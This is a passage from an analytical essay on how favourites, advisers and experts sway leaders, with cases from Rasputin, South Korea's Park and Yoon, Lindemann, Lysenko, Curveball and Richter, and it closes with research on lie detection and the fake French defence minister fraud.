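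Rumour also gave Rasputin some of the power that people imagined he had. He boasted of his connections, and his barely literate notes asking for favours circulated through the government. Stepan Beletsky, the deputy interior minister, received more and more requests from him to excuse men from service at the front, and noticed that the men all came from wealthy families. An official who received one of these notes couldn't know whether the tsar would back Rasputin, so he might comply out of fear for his job, without being persuaded of anything. If he did, his compliance served as a kind of social proof, giving other officials more reason to think that Rasputin was powerful.

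A favourite can usually take the blame for his ruler, but Rasputin couldn't do this for Tsar Nicholas II because the rumours about him also involved the tsar's wife. Monarchists murdered Rasputin in December 1916, partly to rescue the dynasty's reputation, but Nicholas abdicated less than three months later.

### Choi Soon-sil and President Park

Judges have some advantages over historians of the tsar's court, because they can seize a computer, question an aide and check his account against his phone records. South Korean judges have done this twice in the past decade, in cases involving presidents who took help from someone with no official post.

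Park Geun-hye, who became president in 2013, had been friends with Choi Soon-sil for decades. The Constitutional Court removed Park from office on 10 March 2017. According to its judgment, an aide sent Choi official documents, some of them secret, with Park's approval. Choi commented on them, sometimes rewrote them, and altered the president's schedule. She also recommended people for public posts, and some of those appointed then helped her make money. Park's office got large companies to give about 77 billion won, almost 70 million dollars, to two new foundations for culture and sport. Park and Choi decided who worked there and what the foundations did, so the donors had no say in running them.

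The evidence that Choi changed the president's decisions is unusually clear on some smaller matters. The car maker Hyundai began buying from a little-known parts supplier after the president's office recommended it. The supplier's owner was an acquaintance of Choi's, and there is no other known reason for a president to take an interest in the firm.

The court did not find that Choi had decided Park's policy on North Korea or the economy, although many protesters at the time believed that Choi was running the country. Someone can edit a speech without changing its policy. The court also found too little evidence that Park had forced out culture ministry officials because they were obstructing Choi.

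Park admitted she had asked Choi for help with speeches, but said she hadn't known her friend was profiting. If that was true, Choi captured her on the appointments and the favours to companies, because Park would have objected if she had known the facts. The criminal courts did not believe her and convicted the two women as partners in taking bribes. On the courts' account, Park knew what she was doing, and she and Choi deceived the public.

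### Noh, Kim and President Yoon

Yoon Suk Yeol, a prosecutor whom DW credits with a key role in Park's impeachment, became president in 2022. On the night of 3 December 2024 he declared martial law, banned political activity and sent troops to the National Assembly, where the opposition had a majority. According to JURIST's *Former South Korea president sentenced to life in prison*, the troops had orders to blockade the building and detain senior politicians. Enough members got inside to vote down the declaration, and martial law ended about six hours after Yoon announced it.

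Yoon's defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, had recommended martial law and planned it with Noh Sang-won, a retired head of the Defence Intelligence Command who held no post. If Noh had persuaded Kim and Kim had persuaded Yoon, a private citizen would have come close to overthrowing the constitution of a rich democracy by persuasion alone.

Influence usually shrinks as it passes along a chain like this. Suppose Noh's efforts raised the chance that Kim would recommend martial law by 0.5, and Kim's recommendation raised the chance that Yoon would declare it by 0.4. If Noh could affect Yoon only through Kim's recommendation, his effect on the declaration was

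0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

If Yoon would have gone ahead whatever Kim said, Kim had no effect on the decision, and neither did Noh, even if he dominated Kim completely. The same reasoning applies to Rasputin, who mostly reached Nicholas through Alexandra.

On 19 February 2026, the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection, Kim to 30 years and Noh to 18. Two police chiefs received 12 and 10 years, and the head of the Assembly's guards received three. The court acquitted two other men.

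Financial News' *Kim Yong-hyun, Noh Sang-won and Others Sentenced to Prison* (2026) reports a finding that Noh and Kim devised the detailed plan together, and that Noh brought in people from his old command. This makes Noh an important planner, but it doesn't show whether Kim would have wanted martial law without him, or how a retired officer gained the minister's confidence.

There is more evidence about Kim and Yoon. The Asia Business Daily's *'Insurrection Ringleader' Yoon Gets Life in First Trial* reports that the judges found Kim had recommended martial law and helped with its overall design. But Yoon also had a motive of his own, because the opposition had been blocking his bills and impeaching his officials. Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) notes that Yoon said repeatedly, in and out of court, that he had felt compelled to warn the nation about the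 Assembly. The court treated those statements as proof that he meant to paralyse the Assembly.

Two other cases add to the evidence against him. On 4 December 2026 the Seoul High Court found that Yoon had approved drone flights into North Korea to provoke it and create conditions for declaring martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). The court cut his sentence in that case from 30 years to 23. In July the Supreme Court had upheld a seven-year sentence for several other offences. ICTJ's *South Korea's Supreme Court Upholds Prison Sentence for Yoon* (2026) lists among these offences infringing his ministers' right to deliberate before he declared martial law, and then falsifying the official proclamation to hide this. A persuader who wants to capture a leader has to keep objections away from him, but Yoon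 shut out his ministers' objections himself.

The evidence therefore shows that Yoon was willing rather than captured. He had made Kim defence minister only three months earlier. He still maintains that martial law was a legitimate use of his powers, so there is no sign that he regrets listening to Kim. Kim and Noh may still have made a difference by giving an angry president a plan and someone to carry it out. If his defence minister had refused, Yoon might only have complained about the Assembly.

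The appeals could change this picture somewhat. Prosecutors say that Yoon prepared for about a year. The first court disagreed, partly because the operation was so crude, and it did not accept Noh's notebooks as evidence of the preparations. The Korea Times (2026) reports in *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon on insurrection charges* that prosecutors are contesting that decision. Yoon will look even more willing if the notebooks show that he was involved early, but Noh and Kim will look more like the source of the idea if the notebooks show them planning well before he was. The appeal verdict on the insurrection charge is due on 26 January 2027, according to Hwang's *Two years after martial law* (2026).

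### American presidents and their advisers

Yoon chose a minister who agreed with him and then took that minister's advice. Any leader can do this, so an adviser's influence is hard to measure from one case. The political scientists Tyler Jost, Joshua Kertzer, Eric Min and Robert Schub collected the records of 2,685 meetings between 1947 and 1988 in which American presidents, from Harry Truman to Ronald Reagan, discussed foreign policy with their advisers. Of these, 791 were formal meetings of the National Security Council. The rest were informal, and some involved only the president and one other person.

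The researchers wanted to know whether hawks, people who tend to favour using force, moved presidents towards conflict. Judging who was a hawk from the meetings would have been circular, so they estimated it from people's backgrounds. In Cold War surveys, members of the foreign policy elite had answered fifteen questions on topics such as containing communism by force. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict those answers from facts like party, decade of birth, combat experience and diplomatic career, then used it to score each of the 1,134 people who spoke at the meetings. Separately, research assistants found 950 decisions about adversaries in the records. They classed 702 as conflictual, which covered anything from a threat to the use of force, and 248 as cooperative.

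Advisers mostly argued as their scores predicted. In a sample of meetings, people at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72 per cent more likely than people at the 20th to recommend a highly conflictual policy. Presidents also made more conflictual decisions when their advisers were more hawkish. When the researchers weighted each adviser's score by how much he spoke, the expected number of conflictual decisions more than tripled from the most dovish group of advisers to the most hawkish. It rose more than sixfold when they used a plain average of everyone who spoke, including the president. The president's own score had no consistent relationship with the decisions, but eight presidents are too few to say much about that.

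These multiples are less dramatic than they sound, because they compare the two ends of the scale and few real changes of personnel are that large. The 2,685 meetings also produced only 702 conflictual decisions, so most meetings produced none. But a president makes many decisions over four or eight years, and a modest influence on each would add up.

The harder problem is that nobody assigned advisers to meetings at random. A president who has already decided to be tough may invite the hawks, who will then seem to have persuaded him. To deal with this, the researchers compared meetings within the same administration, which removes any fixed difference between presidents, and adjusted for the topics on the agenda and for recent military disputes. They also checked whether presidents simply hired people like themselves. They apparently didn't, because hawkishness varied at least five times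 as much within administrations as between them. Finally, the researchers set the meetings aside, looked at the country's behaviour month by month, and found that the United States got into more militarised disputes when its senior security officials were more hawkish.

I find no single gap in these checks that would explain the result away, but they can't exclude every alternative.

A president whose attitude hardened over a few months might both promote hawks and start conflicts, which would make the advisers look responsible for the effects of his own change in attitude. The study also doesn't distinguish a president who changed his mind from one who had no view until his advisers supplied it, though the researchers think other scholars could use the same records to do so.

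The meetings don't look much like cases of an adviser capturing a president. About a third of the presidents' remarks in one sample asked for information or advice, and 64 per cent of the meetings included some disagreement. But the study measures the combined influence of a group of advisers, most of whom had rivals in the room. It would also miss an adviser who persuaded a leader through private notes, as Frederick Lindemann often did with his friend Winston Churchill. The researchers expect their findings to apply less well to rulers who can punish dissent, which would include Nicholas II. Still, hawkish advisers had as much effect on experienced presidents as on inexperienced ones, which should worry leaders in democracies.

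### Whether more advisers would help

If one dominant adviser is dangerous, the obvious remedy is to have several. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, tested a related hope, that groups correct the biases of the individuals in them. They ran three large experiments on biases that make people more hawkish:

- People take bigger risks when they are losing. Kertzer compares this to a gambler who doubles down after a bad run.
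- The more an action hurts them, the more likely people are to think that someone did it on purpose.
- People think less of a proposal when it comes from an opponent, even if they might have made the same proposal themselves.

Groups showed these biases as strongly as individuals did. It made little difference whether a group had a leader or decided as equals. Diverse groups were about as biased as like-minded ones, and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. In Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn’t just one man making call* (2022), Kertzer added that groups sometimes seem to do worse than individuals, and may even be more willing to take risks when losing. The experiments took place online, so the participants were not cabinet ministers with years of experience and careers to protect. But there is no strong reason to assume ministers are free of these biases.

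Adding advisers helps most when their mistakes are independent. Suppose that each of five advisers has a 30 per cent chance of missing a fraud. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 per cent. If they all have the same blind spot, the chance is still 30 per cent, and the leader may feel safer because five people agreed.

The experiments didn't include a persuader with something to hide, so they don't show that rivals are useless against one. A rival can still check the accounts or call the supposed witness, but he is less likely to do so when the persuader's story fits what everyone already believes. For example, an adviser who tells a war cabinet that the enemy's peace offer is a trick will probably face fewer questions than one who says the offer is sincere.

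Advisers also have to be willing to object. Yoon's prime minister, Han Duck-soo, could have objected to the martial law declaration. The Korea Times' *Appeals court cuts ex-PM’s sentence to 15 years* (2026) reports that judges found he instead gave it procedural legitimacy. Even when advisers do object, a leader can ignore them. In 1915 most of Nicholas's ministers told him that taking command of the army would be a disaster. He took command anyway and dismissed several of them within a few months.

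## Experts and informants whom leaders did not check

Nicholas II could follow his ministers' arguments in 1915, though he ignored them. A leader who hears a claim about physics or plant breeding often can't follow the arguments, so he has to judge the person making the claim. A persuader has more control over how he comes across than over whether his claim is true.

The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson should choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence:

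- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each one answers the other
- whether other experts agree
- the expert's credentials, and what people who can judge expertise think of them
- any interest or bias that might affect the expert's view
- the expert's track record

A good talker may win an argument even when he is wrong, and a charming one can hide his interests. Track records are harder to fake, at least when laypeople can see the results for themselves. For example, someone who can't calculate the date of the next eclipse can still check an astronomer's prediction by watching the sky that day.

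Agreement among experts or advisers means little if one of them is repeating what another says. Goldman made this point about a guru's followers, however many there are. Coady replied in *When experts disagree* that this isn't always true. For example, a follower who chose her guru carefully gives us some reason to think well of him. That seems right, but it doesn't help a leader who doesn't know how the followers chose.

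### Lindemann and the bombing of Germany

Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist, became friends with Winston Churchill in 1921. Langworth's *Frederick Lindemann* describes Lindemann's knack for explaining complicated science so that anyone could understand it. Churchill needed this help, as his mathematics was so bad that he twice failed the entrance exam for Sandhurst, the army's officer school, according to The Past's *Churchill and the scientists*.

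On 30 March 1942 Lindemann sent Churchill a short minute about what Britain could achieve by bombing German towns. He reasoned roughly as follows:

- A bomber flies about 14 missions with 3 tons of bombs each, so it drops about 40 tons before the enemy destroys it.
- Britain will build about 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943, and together they can drop 400,000 tons.
- If half of that lands on built-up areas, they will receive 200,000 tons.
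- Judging by German raids on Birmingham and Hull, each ton makes 100 to 200 people homeless.

Multiplying the last two figures gives 20 to 40 million homeless people. Germany's 58 largest towns had about 22 million inhabitants, so Lindemann concluded that most of them would lose their homes. He had little doubt that this would break the people's spirit.

Sir Henry Tizard, the scientist who had done most to get radar ready for the war, redid Lindemann's calculation three weeks later. He expected 7,000 bombers, because factories usually delivered about 85 per cent of what the government planned. He also pointed out that if every new bomber flew until the Germans shot it down, Britain would end the period with no more bombers than it had at the start. These two corrections halved the tonnage. He then assumed that a quarter of the bombs would hit built-up areas, not half, which left 50,000 tons,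 a quarter of Lindemann's figure.

Lindemann's view of morale was also questionable. He wrote that people in Hull had shown signs of strain. Nine days after his minute, scientists studying the raids on Hull and Birmingham finished a survey that found some anxiety, but no mass antisocial behaviour and no measurable effect on either town's health.

C. P. Snow, a novelist who had recruited scientists for the wartime government, made the dispute famous in lectures at Harvard in 1960, which he published as *Science and Government*. In his version, Tizard found the estimate of destroyed houses five times too high. Snow also claimed that the physicist Patrick Blackett independently found it six times too high (quoted in Wilkie, *Massacre by miscalculation*, 1994). A survey of the damage after the war found it ten times too high, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Snow Continues Parable of Government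 Policy* (1960). Snow recalled that people called Tizard a defeatist.

Snow blamed Lindemann's position more than his arithmetic. Jardine (2012), in *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, quotes Snow's warning that if a scientist holds isolated power as "the only scientist among nonscientists, it is dangerous whoever he is". Churchill could not check the calculation himself, and he was not friends with the scientists who could.

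The main reply to Snow is that the air force had already begun the policy. On 14 February 1942, more than six weeks before Lindemann's minute, the Air Ministry ordered Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. The next day Sir Charles Portal, the head of the air force, made clear that crews should aim at built-up areas, not dockyards or aircraft factories. Langworth therefore argues that the minute strengthened the case for the policy but did not change it. If he is right, Wilkie goes too far in attributing hundreds of thousands of deaths to an error in Lindemann's arithmetic.

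Ministers had accepted the principle of area bombing in 1941, but their Defence Committee never ruled on the February plan. Langworth, who defends Churchill throughout, oversimplifies slightly when he writes that the War Cabinet approved area bombing that month. By March the whole offensive was in trouble, and the air force's supporters badly needed the impressive number that Lindemann gave them. The navy wanted long-range bombers for the Atlantic, and Sir Stafford Cripps, a senior minister, had told Parliament that the government might change its policy. Government of Canada's *The Crucible of War, 1939–1945* quotes Churchill as saying on 13 March that bombing was "better than doing nothing", though he didn't expect it to be decisive.

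Churchill went on listening to other people. Portal and the air minister, Sir Archibald Sinclair, liked the minute but told him which of its assumptions would have to hold, including that half the bombs would hit built-up areas. In April the government asked a judge, Sir John Singleton, what bombing was likely to achieve, and he couldn't reach a clear answer. Bomber Command gave up six squadrons to the war at sea that year. Churchill also refused to accept its new commander Sir Arthur Harris's claim that bombing could win the war by itself.

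Lindemann influenced bombing policy, but this was probably not capture. He had almost no effect on the decision to bomb cities, because others had made it before he wrote. He probably did affect how many bombers Britain built and kept for that purpose, but nobody can say by how much. Snow also exaggerated the disagreement. Tizard told Sinclair that he did not fundamentally disagree with the bombing policy, but thought it could not be decisive with so small a force.

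Blackett was less forgiving. Jardine quotes his later estimate that 160,000 American and British airmen and about 500,000 Germans died in the offensive, while German war production kept rising. He confessed to "a haunting sense of personal failure" and wondered whether he and Tizard could have changed the decision by being more persuasive.

### Lysenko and Stalin

Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist, rejected genetics. He believed that plants pass on changes caused by their surroundings, and that farmers could therefore remake a crop quickly by treating it differently. He claimed, for example, to have turned winter wheat into spring wheat. According to *Lysenkoism in Biology*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, such claims had no scientific merit but appealed to leaders desperate for more food. Stalin and his colleagues also liked Lysenko's plain speech, which they thought more proletarian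 than the caution of academic scientists.

A plant breeder can test this kind of claim by growing treated and untreated seed side by side for a few seasons. Lysenko relied heavily on questionnaires he sent to collective farms, whose managers had good reason to report success. A layperson can judge an expert's track record more easily than other evidence, but the record Stalin saw was biased in Lysenko's favour.

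The Soviet Union had excellent geneticists who could have corrected Lysenko's claims. The best known was Nikolai Vavilov, who founded the country's agricultural academy in 1929. The authorities dismissed him as its head in 1935, and Lysenko later took it over. They arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died in prison. Some of Lysenko's critics persisted. In 1947 the main Soviet philosophical journal published an article against him, and biologists repeated its criticisms at conferences. In April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, a chemist whose father was one of Stalin's closest colleagues, criticised him in front of party officials.

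*Stalin och Lysenko* (Medvedev, 2003) describes how, on 23 July, Georgy Malenkov, a senior party leader, sent Stalin a draft report by Lysenko. Four days later, late on his first day back after an illness, Stalin met Malenkov and Lysenko in the Kremlin so that they could get his approval. He had edited the draft himself, removing many of Lysenko's attacks on "bourgeois" biology. Next to a claim that every science belongs to a social class, he wrote "Ha-ha-ha" and asked about mathematics.

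Lysenko delivered the report on 31 July. Offord's *Stamping Out Science, 1948* describes an audience of hundreds of biologists, economists and other specialists. At the end of the session, Lysenko announced that the party's Central Committee had approved what he said, which made further argument dangerous. Geneticists had to renounce their views in public, and some in the Soviet bloc went to prison or died. In parts of the bloc, universities did not teach genetics again until the early 1960s.

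Stalin was not simply obeying Lysenko, whose philosophy he corrected in marginal notes. He had written approvingly of the inheritance of acquired characteristics as early as 1906, long before he heard of Lysenko. By 1948 the Cold War had begun, and Lysenko was useful because a separate Soviet biology suited Stalin's wider campaign against Western influence. The minister in the invented railway case found an economist useful in much the same way. Without Lysenko, Stalin would probably still have attacked Western ideas in some science, though perhaps not in genetics.

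Stalin was also misled. He wanted more grain, and there is no reason to think he would have backed methods he knew would not produce it. Lysenko therefore comes closest to capturing him on the practical question of what would make crops grow. But Stalin shares the blame, because his government had imprisoned or frightened the people who could have told him that the methods would not work.

### Curveball and the Iraq war

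In 1999 an Iraqi named Rafid Ahmed Alwan arrived at a refugee centre in Germany and came to the attention of German intelligence. He said he was a chemical engineer who had worked on Iraq's secret truck-mounted biological weapons laboratories. American officials knew him by the code name Curveball. The National Security Archive, a research group that collects government documents, quotes a CBS description of him as a liar, a thief and a poor student. In 2011 he admitted he had invented the story.

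President George W. Bush set up the WMD Commission to find out why American intelligence had been so wrong about Iraq. In its March 2005 report, the commission concluded that Iraq had had no stockpiles of biological agents and no mobile laboratories. American analysts had thought in the late 1990s that Iraq could have biological weapons, but in their formal assessment of October 2002 they wrote that it did have them, and that its programme was larger than before the 1991 Gulf War. They based their claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories primarily on Curveball's information. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, the commission called the agencies' reliance on him the "primary reason" they misjudged the biological programme.

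The most obvious check was to question him, but a Los Angeles Times investigation found that the CIA could not interview him until a year after the invasion. It also found that officials ignored several warnings that he was unreliable. The commission's first finding on biological weapons, which OnTheIssues reprints, was that the Pentagon's intelligence service had not even tried to validate his reports.

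Officials did rely on one check that was close to useless. In December 2002 an aide to the CIA's deputy director wrote that American contractors had confirmed or replicated the design Curveball described, and that it worked. Milton Leitenberg, an arms control expert, investigated this claim and concluded that nobody had built even a mock-up, according to an analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists.

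Even a real replication would have shown only that such a laboratory was possible. Suppose every truthful engineer, and four in five lying ones, can describe a workable design. An analyst who gave Curveball's story a 50 per cent chance of being true should then raise that to only 56 per cent on learning that the design works. Checking the wrong thing can make people more trusting, as regulators' examinations of Bernard Madoff's firm also did.

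A better test came in February 2003, when United Nations inspectors visited the site where Curveball said he had worked. They found a wall where the trucks were supposed to drive in, and their samples showed no trace of biological weapons. The Arms Control Association notes that before the United States and its allies invaded in March, inspectors also reported finding no evidence of stockpiles in Iraq, though they could not account for some of its older weapons.

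The timing suggests that the war didn't depend on Curveball. In July 2002, more than two months before the assessment that relied on him, the head of British foreign intelligence returned from Washington and reported that people there now saw military action as inevitable. American leaders also accused Iraq of having chemical weapons and a nuclear programme, mostly on the basis of other evidence, which was also wrong. Without Curveball, they would still have had a case, but a less vivid one. Bush cited the mobile laboratories in at least four speeches and statements before the war, and his secretary of state, Colin Powell, described them to the United Nations.

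The commission could not settle this question because its mandate didn't cover how policymakers had used the intelligence. My guess is that Curveball raised the chance of war by a few percentage points at most. But even an M of 0.02 matters a great deal in a decision about whether to start a war.

If Curveball captured anyone, it was the analysts rather than Bush, who never met him. They relied mainly on his word for their view of one subject, changed that view because of it, and would have objected if they had known the truth. Bush was more like the fund manager who invested because her careful friends had, since he saw a conclusion that several agencies endorsed. The analysts had failed to tell policymakers how much of it came from one man.

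### Richter's fusion reactor

Ronald Richter, an Austrian-born scientist, persuaded President Juan Perón of Argentina that he could produce energy by controlled nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun. Perón gave him a secret laboratory on Huemul Island, in a lake near Bariloche. Perón also gave Richter a blank cheque and made him his personal representative in the area, according to Physics Today's *More on the Value of Ronald Richter's Work*. In March 1951 Perón announced that Argentina had succeeded.

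No other country had done this, so Perón had good reason to ask for a second opinion. According to Physics Today's *Ronald Richter, Genius or Nut?*, doubters in Perón's entourage approached the German physicist Werner Heisenberg, who passed the question to his colleague Karl Wirtz. But the project continued until 1952, when Richter's behaviour had become erratic and Perón appointed a committee of five to inspect it and report directly to him.

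One member of the group was José Balseiro, an Argentine physicist. The group tried to reproduce Richter's results on the island, worked out from basic physics what he was really producing, and concluded that his apparatus was far too cold for fusion. Richter was using electric arcs, which reach tens of thousands of degrees at most, whereas fusion of this kind needs tens of millions. Luzuriaga (2005), in *Even in Translation, Richter's 'Science' Unimpressive*, notes that Balseiro needed only order-of-magnitude calculations, correct to within a factor of about ten, to show that the method could not work. An error of two or three times in either temperature would not have changed the conclusion.

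The committee reported in September 1952, and the government soon ended the project. Physics Today's *End of a Project* cited a December newspaper report that all 300 workers had lost their jobs and that the government had arrested Richter, although officials had not confirmed it.

Perón's case is the clearest capture of the four. He decided on Richter's word, and without Richter he would have had no fusion project to fund. Perón ended the project once he learned the facts, which is good evidence that he would have objected earlier had he known them. It is uncertain whether Richter was a fraud or believed in his work, but he captured Perón in either case. Winterberg (2003), in a letter to Physics Today, took a more favourable view of Richter than most physicists do.

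The false announcement had one good effect. *Proyecto Huemul*, from the international fusion project ITER, connects it with the American physicist Lyman Spitzer's decision to work on fusion. Spitzer had an experimental machine ready in the autumn of 1953.

### The cost of checking and the cost of error

Checking a claim costs something, and leaders can't check everything. It is worth doing when

C < p × d × L

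Here C is the cost of the check, p is the chance that the claim is false, d is the chance that the check exposes a false claim and the leader then acts on the result, and L is the loss he would avoid.

In Richter's case the potential loss, L, was large. According to a letter in Physics Today, his project cost 300 million dollars in mid-1950s money, which seems too high for a laboratory with 300 workers. If the real loss was 10 million dollars, and a 100,000-dollar inspection had an 80 per cent chance of stopping a worthless project, Perón should have ordered the inspection at the start even if he thought there was only a 2 per cent chance that Richter was wrong. The expected saving would have been 0.02 × 0.8 × 10 million, or 160,000 dollars, which is more than the inspection cost.

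The other checks were cheap too, compared with what was at stake:

| Claim | A good check | Cost of the check | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindemann's bombing estimate | Another scientist repeats the calculation | A few days' work | Aircraft, crews and factory time that might have done more elsewhere |
| Lysenko's farming methods | Side-by-side field trials | A few growing seasons | Wasted harvests and decades of damage to Soviet genetics |
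| Curveball's laboratories | Questioning him and visiting the site | Days or weeks, with German and Iraqi cooperation | A false public argument for war, and possibly some of the responsibility for it |
| Richter's reactor | Inspection by physicists | Weeks or months | A large research budget and Argentina's embarrassment |

The entries for Lindemann and Curveball depend on how much each man changed events, and that is uncertain. After the war, Tizard argued that Britain had spent more manpower on bombing Germany than the damage was worth, according to The Harvard Crimson. But if Britain would have bombed German cities even without Lindemann, his mistake caused only part of that loss. It would also be wrong to blame Curveball for all the losses of the Iraq war.

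In three of these cases, someone had done at least part of the checking before the leader was fully committed, so expense doesn't explain why these leaders were misled. Tizard had redone Lindemann's calculations, geneticists had disputed Lysenko's claims, and inspectors had visited Curveball's site. These checks had little chance of changing the decision because the people in charge could discount the results or punish whoever produced them. A second inspection in Iraq would have added little if officials had already decided that finding no weapons meant Saddam Hussein had hidden them.

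Perón's committee had several advantages over Tizard. Perón wanted a working reactor, so a fake one was no use to him once he stopped believing in it. Richter's error was so large that Perón, unlike Churchill, did not have to weigh one set of careful assumptions against another. The committee also reported directly to Perón, while Tizard sent his criticism of the bombing estimate to Sinclair, who supported the policy, and to Lindemann, who had written the estimate. Lindemann replied that he had used the round figure of 10,000 bombers partly to save the prime minister the trouble of doing arithmetic.

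## Frauds on rich and well-connected people

Investors have a stronger reason than most ministers to check what they hear, because they lose their own money if it is false. Rich investors can also pay accountants and scientists to check for them. Yet banks, charities and financiers left their money with Bernard Madoff for years while he invented their profits. Elizabeth Holmes raised hundreds of millions of dollars for Theranos, whose blood-testing machines could not do most of what she claimed. A gang collected tens of millions of euros by impersonating the French defence minister.

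Almost everyone is bad at spotting liars, which is a better starting point than stupidity for explaining why these victims were fooled. Many of them had made their fortunes partly by judging other people.

### Spotting a liar

In a typical lie-detection experiment, strangers judge whether people are lying or telling the truth, and usually half are lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 reports of such experiments, with 24,483 judges in all. The judges were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They recognised 47 per cent of the lies and 61 per cent of the truths. Police officers, auditors, psychiatrists and others who meet liars at work did no better than other people who judged the same statements.

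These figures suggest that an investor learns very little from a founder's manner. Suppose that one in a hundred proposals is a fraud. If the investor performs like the average judge, she will suspect 47 per cent of the frauds and 39 per cent of the honest proposals. When she does suspect someone, the chance that he is a fraud is

(0.01 × 0.47) / (0.01 × 0.47 + 0.99 × 0.39) ≈ 0.012

That is 1.2 per cent, barely more than the 1 per cent she started with. If he seems honest, the chance falls to about 0.9 per cent. She may still leave the meeting feeling that she has judged him accurately.

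Meeting him could even make her more trusting. Bond and DePaulo found that people who talked to the speaker judged 65 per cent of statements to be true, compared with 56 per cent for outside observers. The size of the gap is uncertain because only 13 groups of judges had talked to the speaker, but a few experiments that compared the two directly also found that people talking to a speaker believe him more than onlookers do.

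The experiments probably overstate how alert people normally are, because the researchers have told participants to look for lies. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, argues that people believe what they hear unless something prompts them to doubt it. He thinks that without a prompt they catch almost no lies. His favourite example is that psychology researchers often hire assistants to pose as participants in a study, and the real participants almost never suspect them.

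Levine thinks that this habit serves people well, since most of what they hear is true and most lies do little damage. Someone who is suspicious of everyone catches more lies but also rejects more truths, and these effects roughly cancel out. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* describes a large replication that fits this view, in which more trusting people believed more statements but were no better or worse at telling true ones from false ones.

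The 54 per cent figure probably doesn't apply directly to a billionaire with a team of advisers, because the liars in these studies are mostly strangers telling unimportant lies and the judges can't go away and make enquiries. Levine and his colleagues objected that the judges usually can't ask questions either, according to *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic* (Jarrett, 2014). When the team let experts question suspects freely, ordinary people who watched the recordings were right 79.1 per cent of the time in one experiment and 93.6 per cent in another (Medical Xpress, 2014). Bond and DePaulo had warned that unusually high scores in this field tend to come from small tests and may be luck, so a good interviewer should probably not expect to reach 93.6 per cent.

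The benefit of knowing something about the facts is better established. *How People \[Try to\] Detect Lies in Everyday Life* (Sánchez, Masip and Herrero, 2021) describes eight experiments in which people judging whether a speaker was lying were right 57 per cent of the time when they saw only the speaker's behaviour, and 75 per cent when they also knew something about the context. In another experiment, people who knew only what the speaker stood to gain by lying were right 97 per cent of the time, while those who also watched the speaker were right 76 per cent of the time.

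Outside the laboratory, people seem to catch most lies through evidence other than the liar's behaviour. Across four studies that asked people how they had discovered a lie, 82 per cent of the clues they mentioned were of this kind: word from someone else, physical evidence, prior knowledge or a confession. But like books about famous favourites, these studies miss undetected cases, because people can't report a lie they still believe.

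### The fake defence minister

In 2015 a gang began calling rich and powerful people in the name of Jean-Yves Le Drian, then France's defence minister. The caller said the French state urgently needed money for secret operations, such as freeing hostages in Syria. The Irish Times' *How fraudster who wore silicone mask of French minister stole millions* reports that after an early target demanded to see the minister, the gang added blurry video calls with a man in a mask. The caller promised that the Bank of France would repay the money. He also said the matter was top secret, which gave people a respectable reason not to ask anyone else.

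The gang approached more than 150 people in 40 countries, and most of them quickly realised something was wrong. Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, was a friend of the real Le Drian and noticed that the caller addressed him with the formal *vous* instead of *tu*. Another target saw spelling mistakes in a letter on discoloured ministry paper. In The Irish Times' *Aga Khan among victims of audacious French ‘scam of the century’*, a French executive said he had recognised the fraud because he knew the minister personally. He thought the victims were people slightly less familiar with the French system, and rich individuals without much of an organisation around them.

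These clues are similar to those people report in studies of everyday lies. Nobody is known to have caught the caller because he sounded nervous. Bongo knew a fact he could check the caller against, and a chief executive at a large company would normally have a finance department that would ask why the money was going to Slovakia.

Two of the victims became suspicious only after they had sent money. Corinne Mentzelopoulos, who owned the Château Margaux wine estate, mentioned to the supposed minister that they had both attended the same kind of preparatory course for an elite college, and he didn't seem to understand her. He also kept referring to Czechoslovakia, which had ceased to exist in 1993. She tried to cancel her transfers, but the money had gone. The Turkish businessman İnan Kıraç told a Turkish newspaper, "I didn't suspect anything because it was very well organised." He eventually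 became suspicious about sending money to a Chinese account and asked French friends and the ambassador. Calling the ambassador before he paid would probably have saved him the money.

News reports disagree about how much the gang took. Most of the disagreement disappears once the money that victims sent is separated from the money they lost. The Aga Khan, the spiritual leader of the Ismaili Muslims, made five transfers worth €19.99 million, but the authorities blocked three of them and he lost €7.7 million. Mentzelopoulos sent €5.95 million. DW's *France* (2020) gives Kıraç's loss as $47 million, or €42 million, while other reports range from €41 million to the €45 million in Euronews' *Gang on trial for impersonating French minister Jean-Yves Le Drian*. Using DW's figure, the three losses in millions of euros are

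7.7 + 5.95 + 42 = 55.65

This agrees with the €55 million total in Mediapart's *Court jails masterminds of fake French minister fraud scam*. The Irish Times' trial report gave higher totals of €75 million and €77.5 million. Counting everything the Aga Khan sent brings the sum to about €68 million, which explains only part of the difference. The Irish Times also reported that Kıraç sent only "several million euros", so its own figures are hard to reconcile.

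The number of victims is less certain than the amount of money taken. Courts and reporters usually say that three people paid, about one in fifty of those approached. About 15 people pressed charges before the trial, so if only three paid, most of the 15 must have been reporting failed attempts. Le Drian's lawyer believed that there were far more victims who were too embarrassed to come forward. This is plausible, but she gave no evidence for a particular number, so it is safest to treat three as the number of known victims.

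A Paris court convicted Gilbert Chikli and Anthony Lasarevitsch of running the fraud in March 2020. Chikli, who already had a conviction for impersonating company bosses, denied the charge. Free Malaysia Today's *Fraudsters who posed as French minister to steal €55 mil get jail* (2020) reports that an appeal court cut his sentence from eleven years to ten that September and upheld Lasarevitsch's seven-year sentence.

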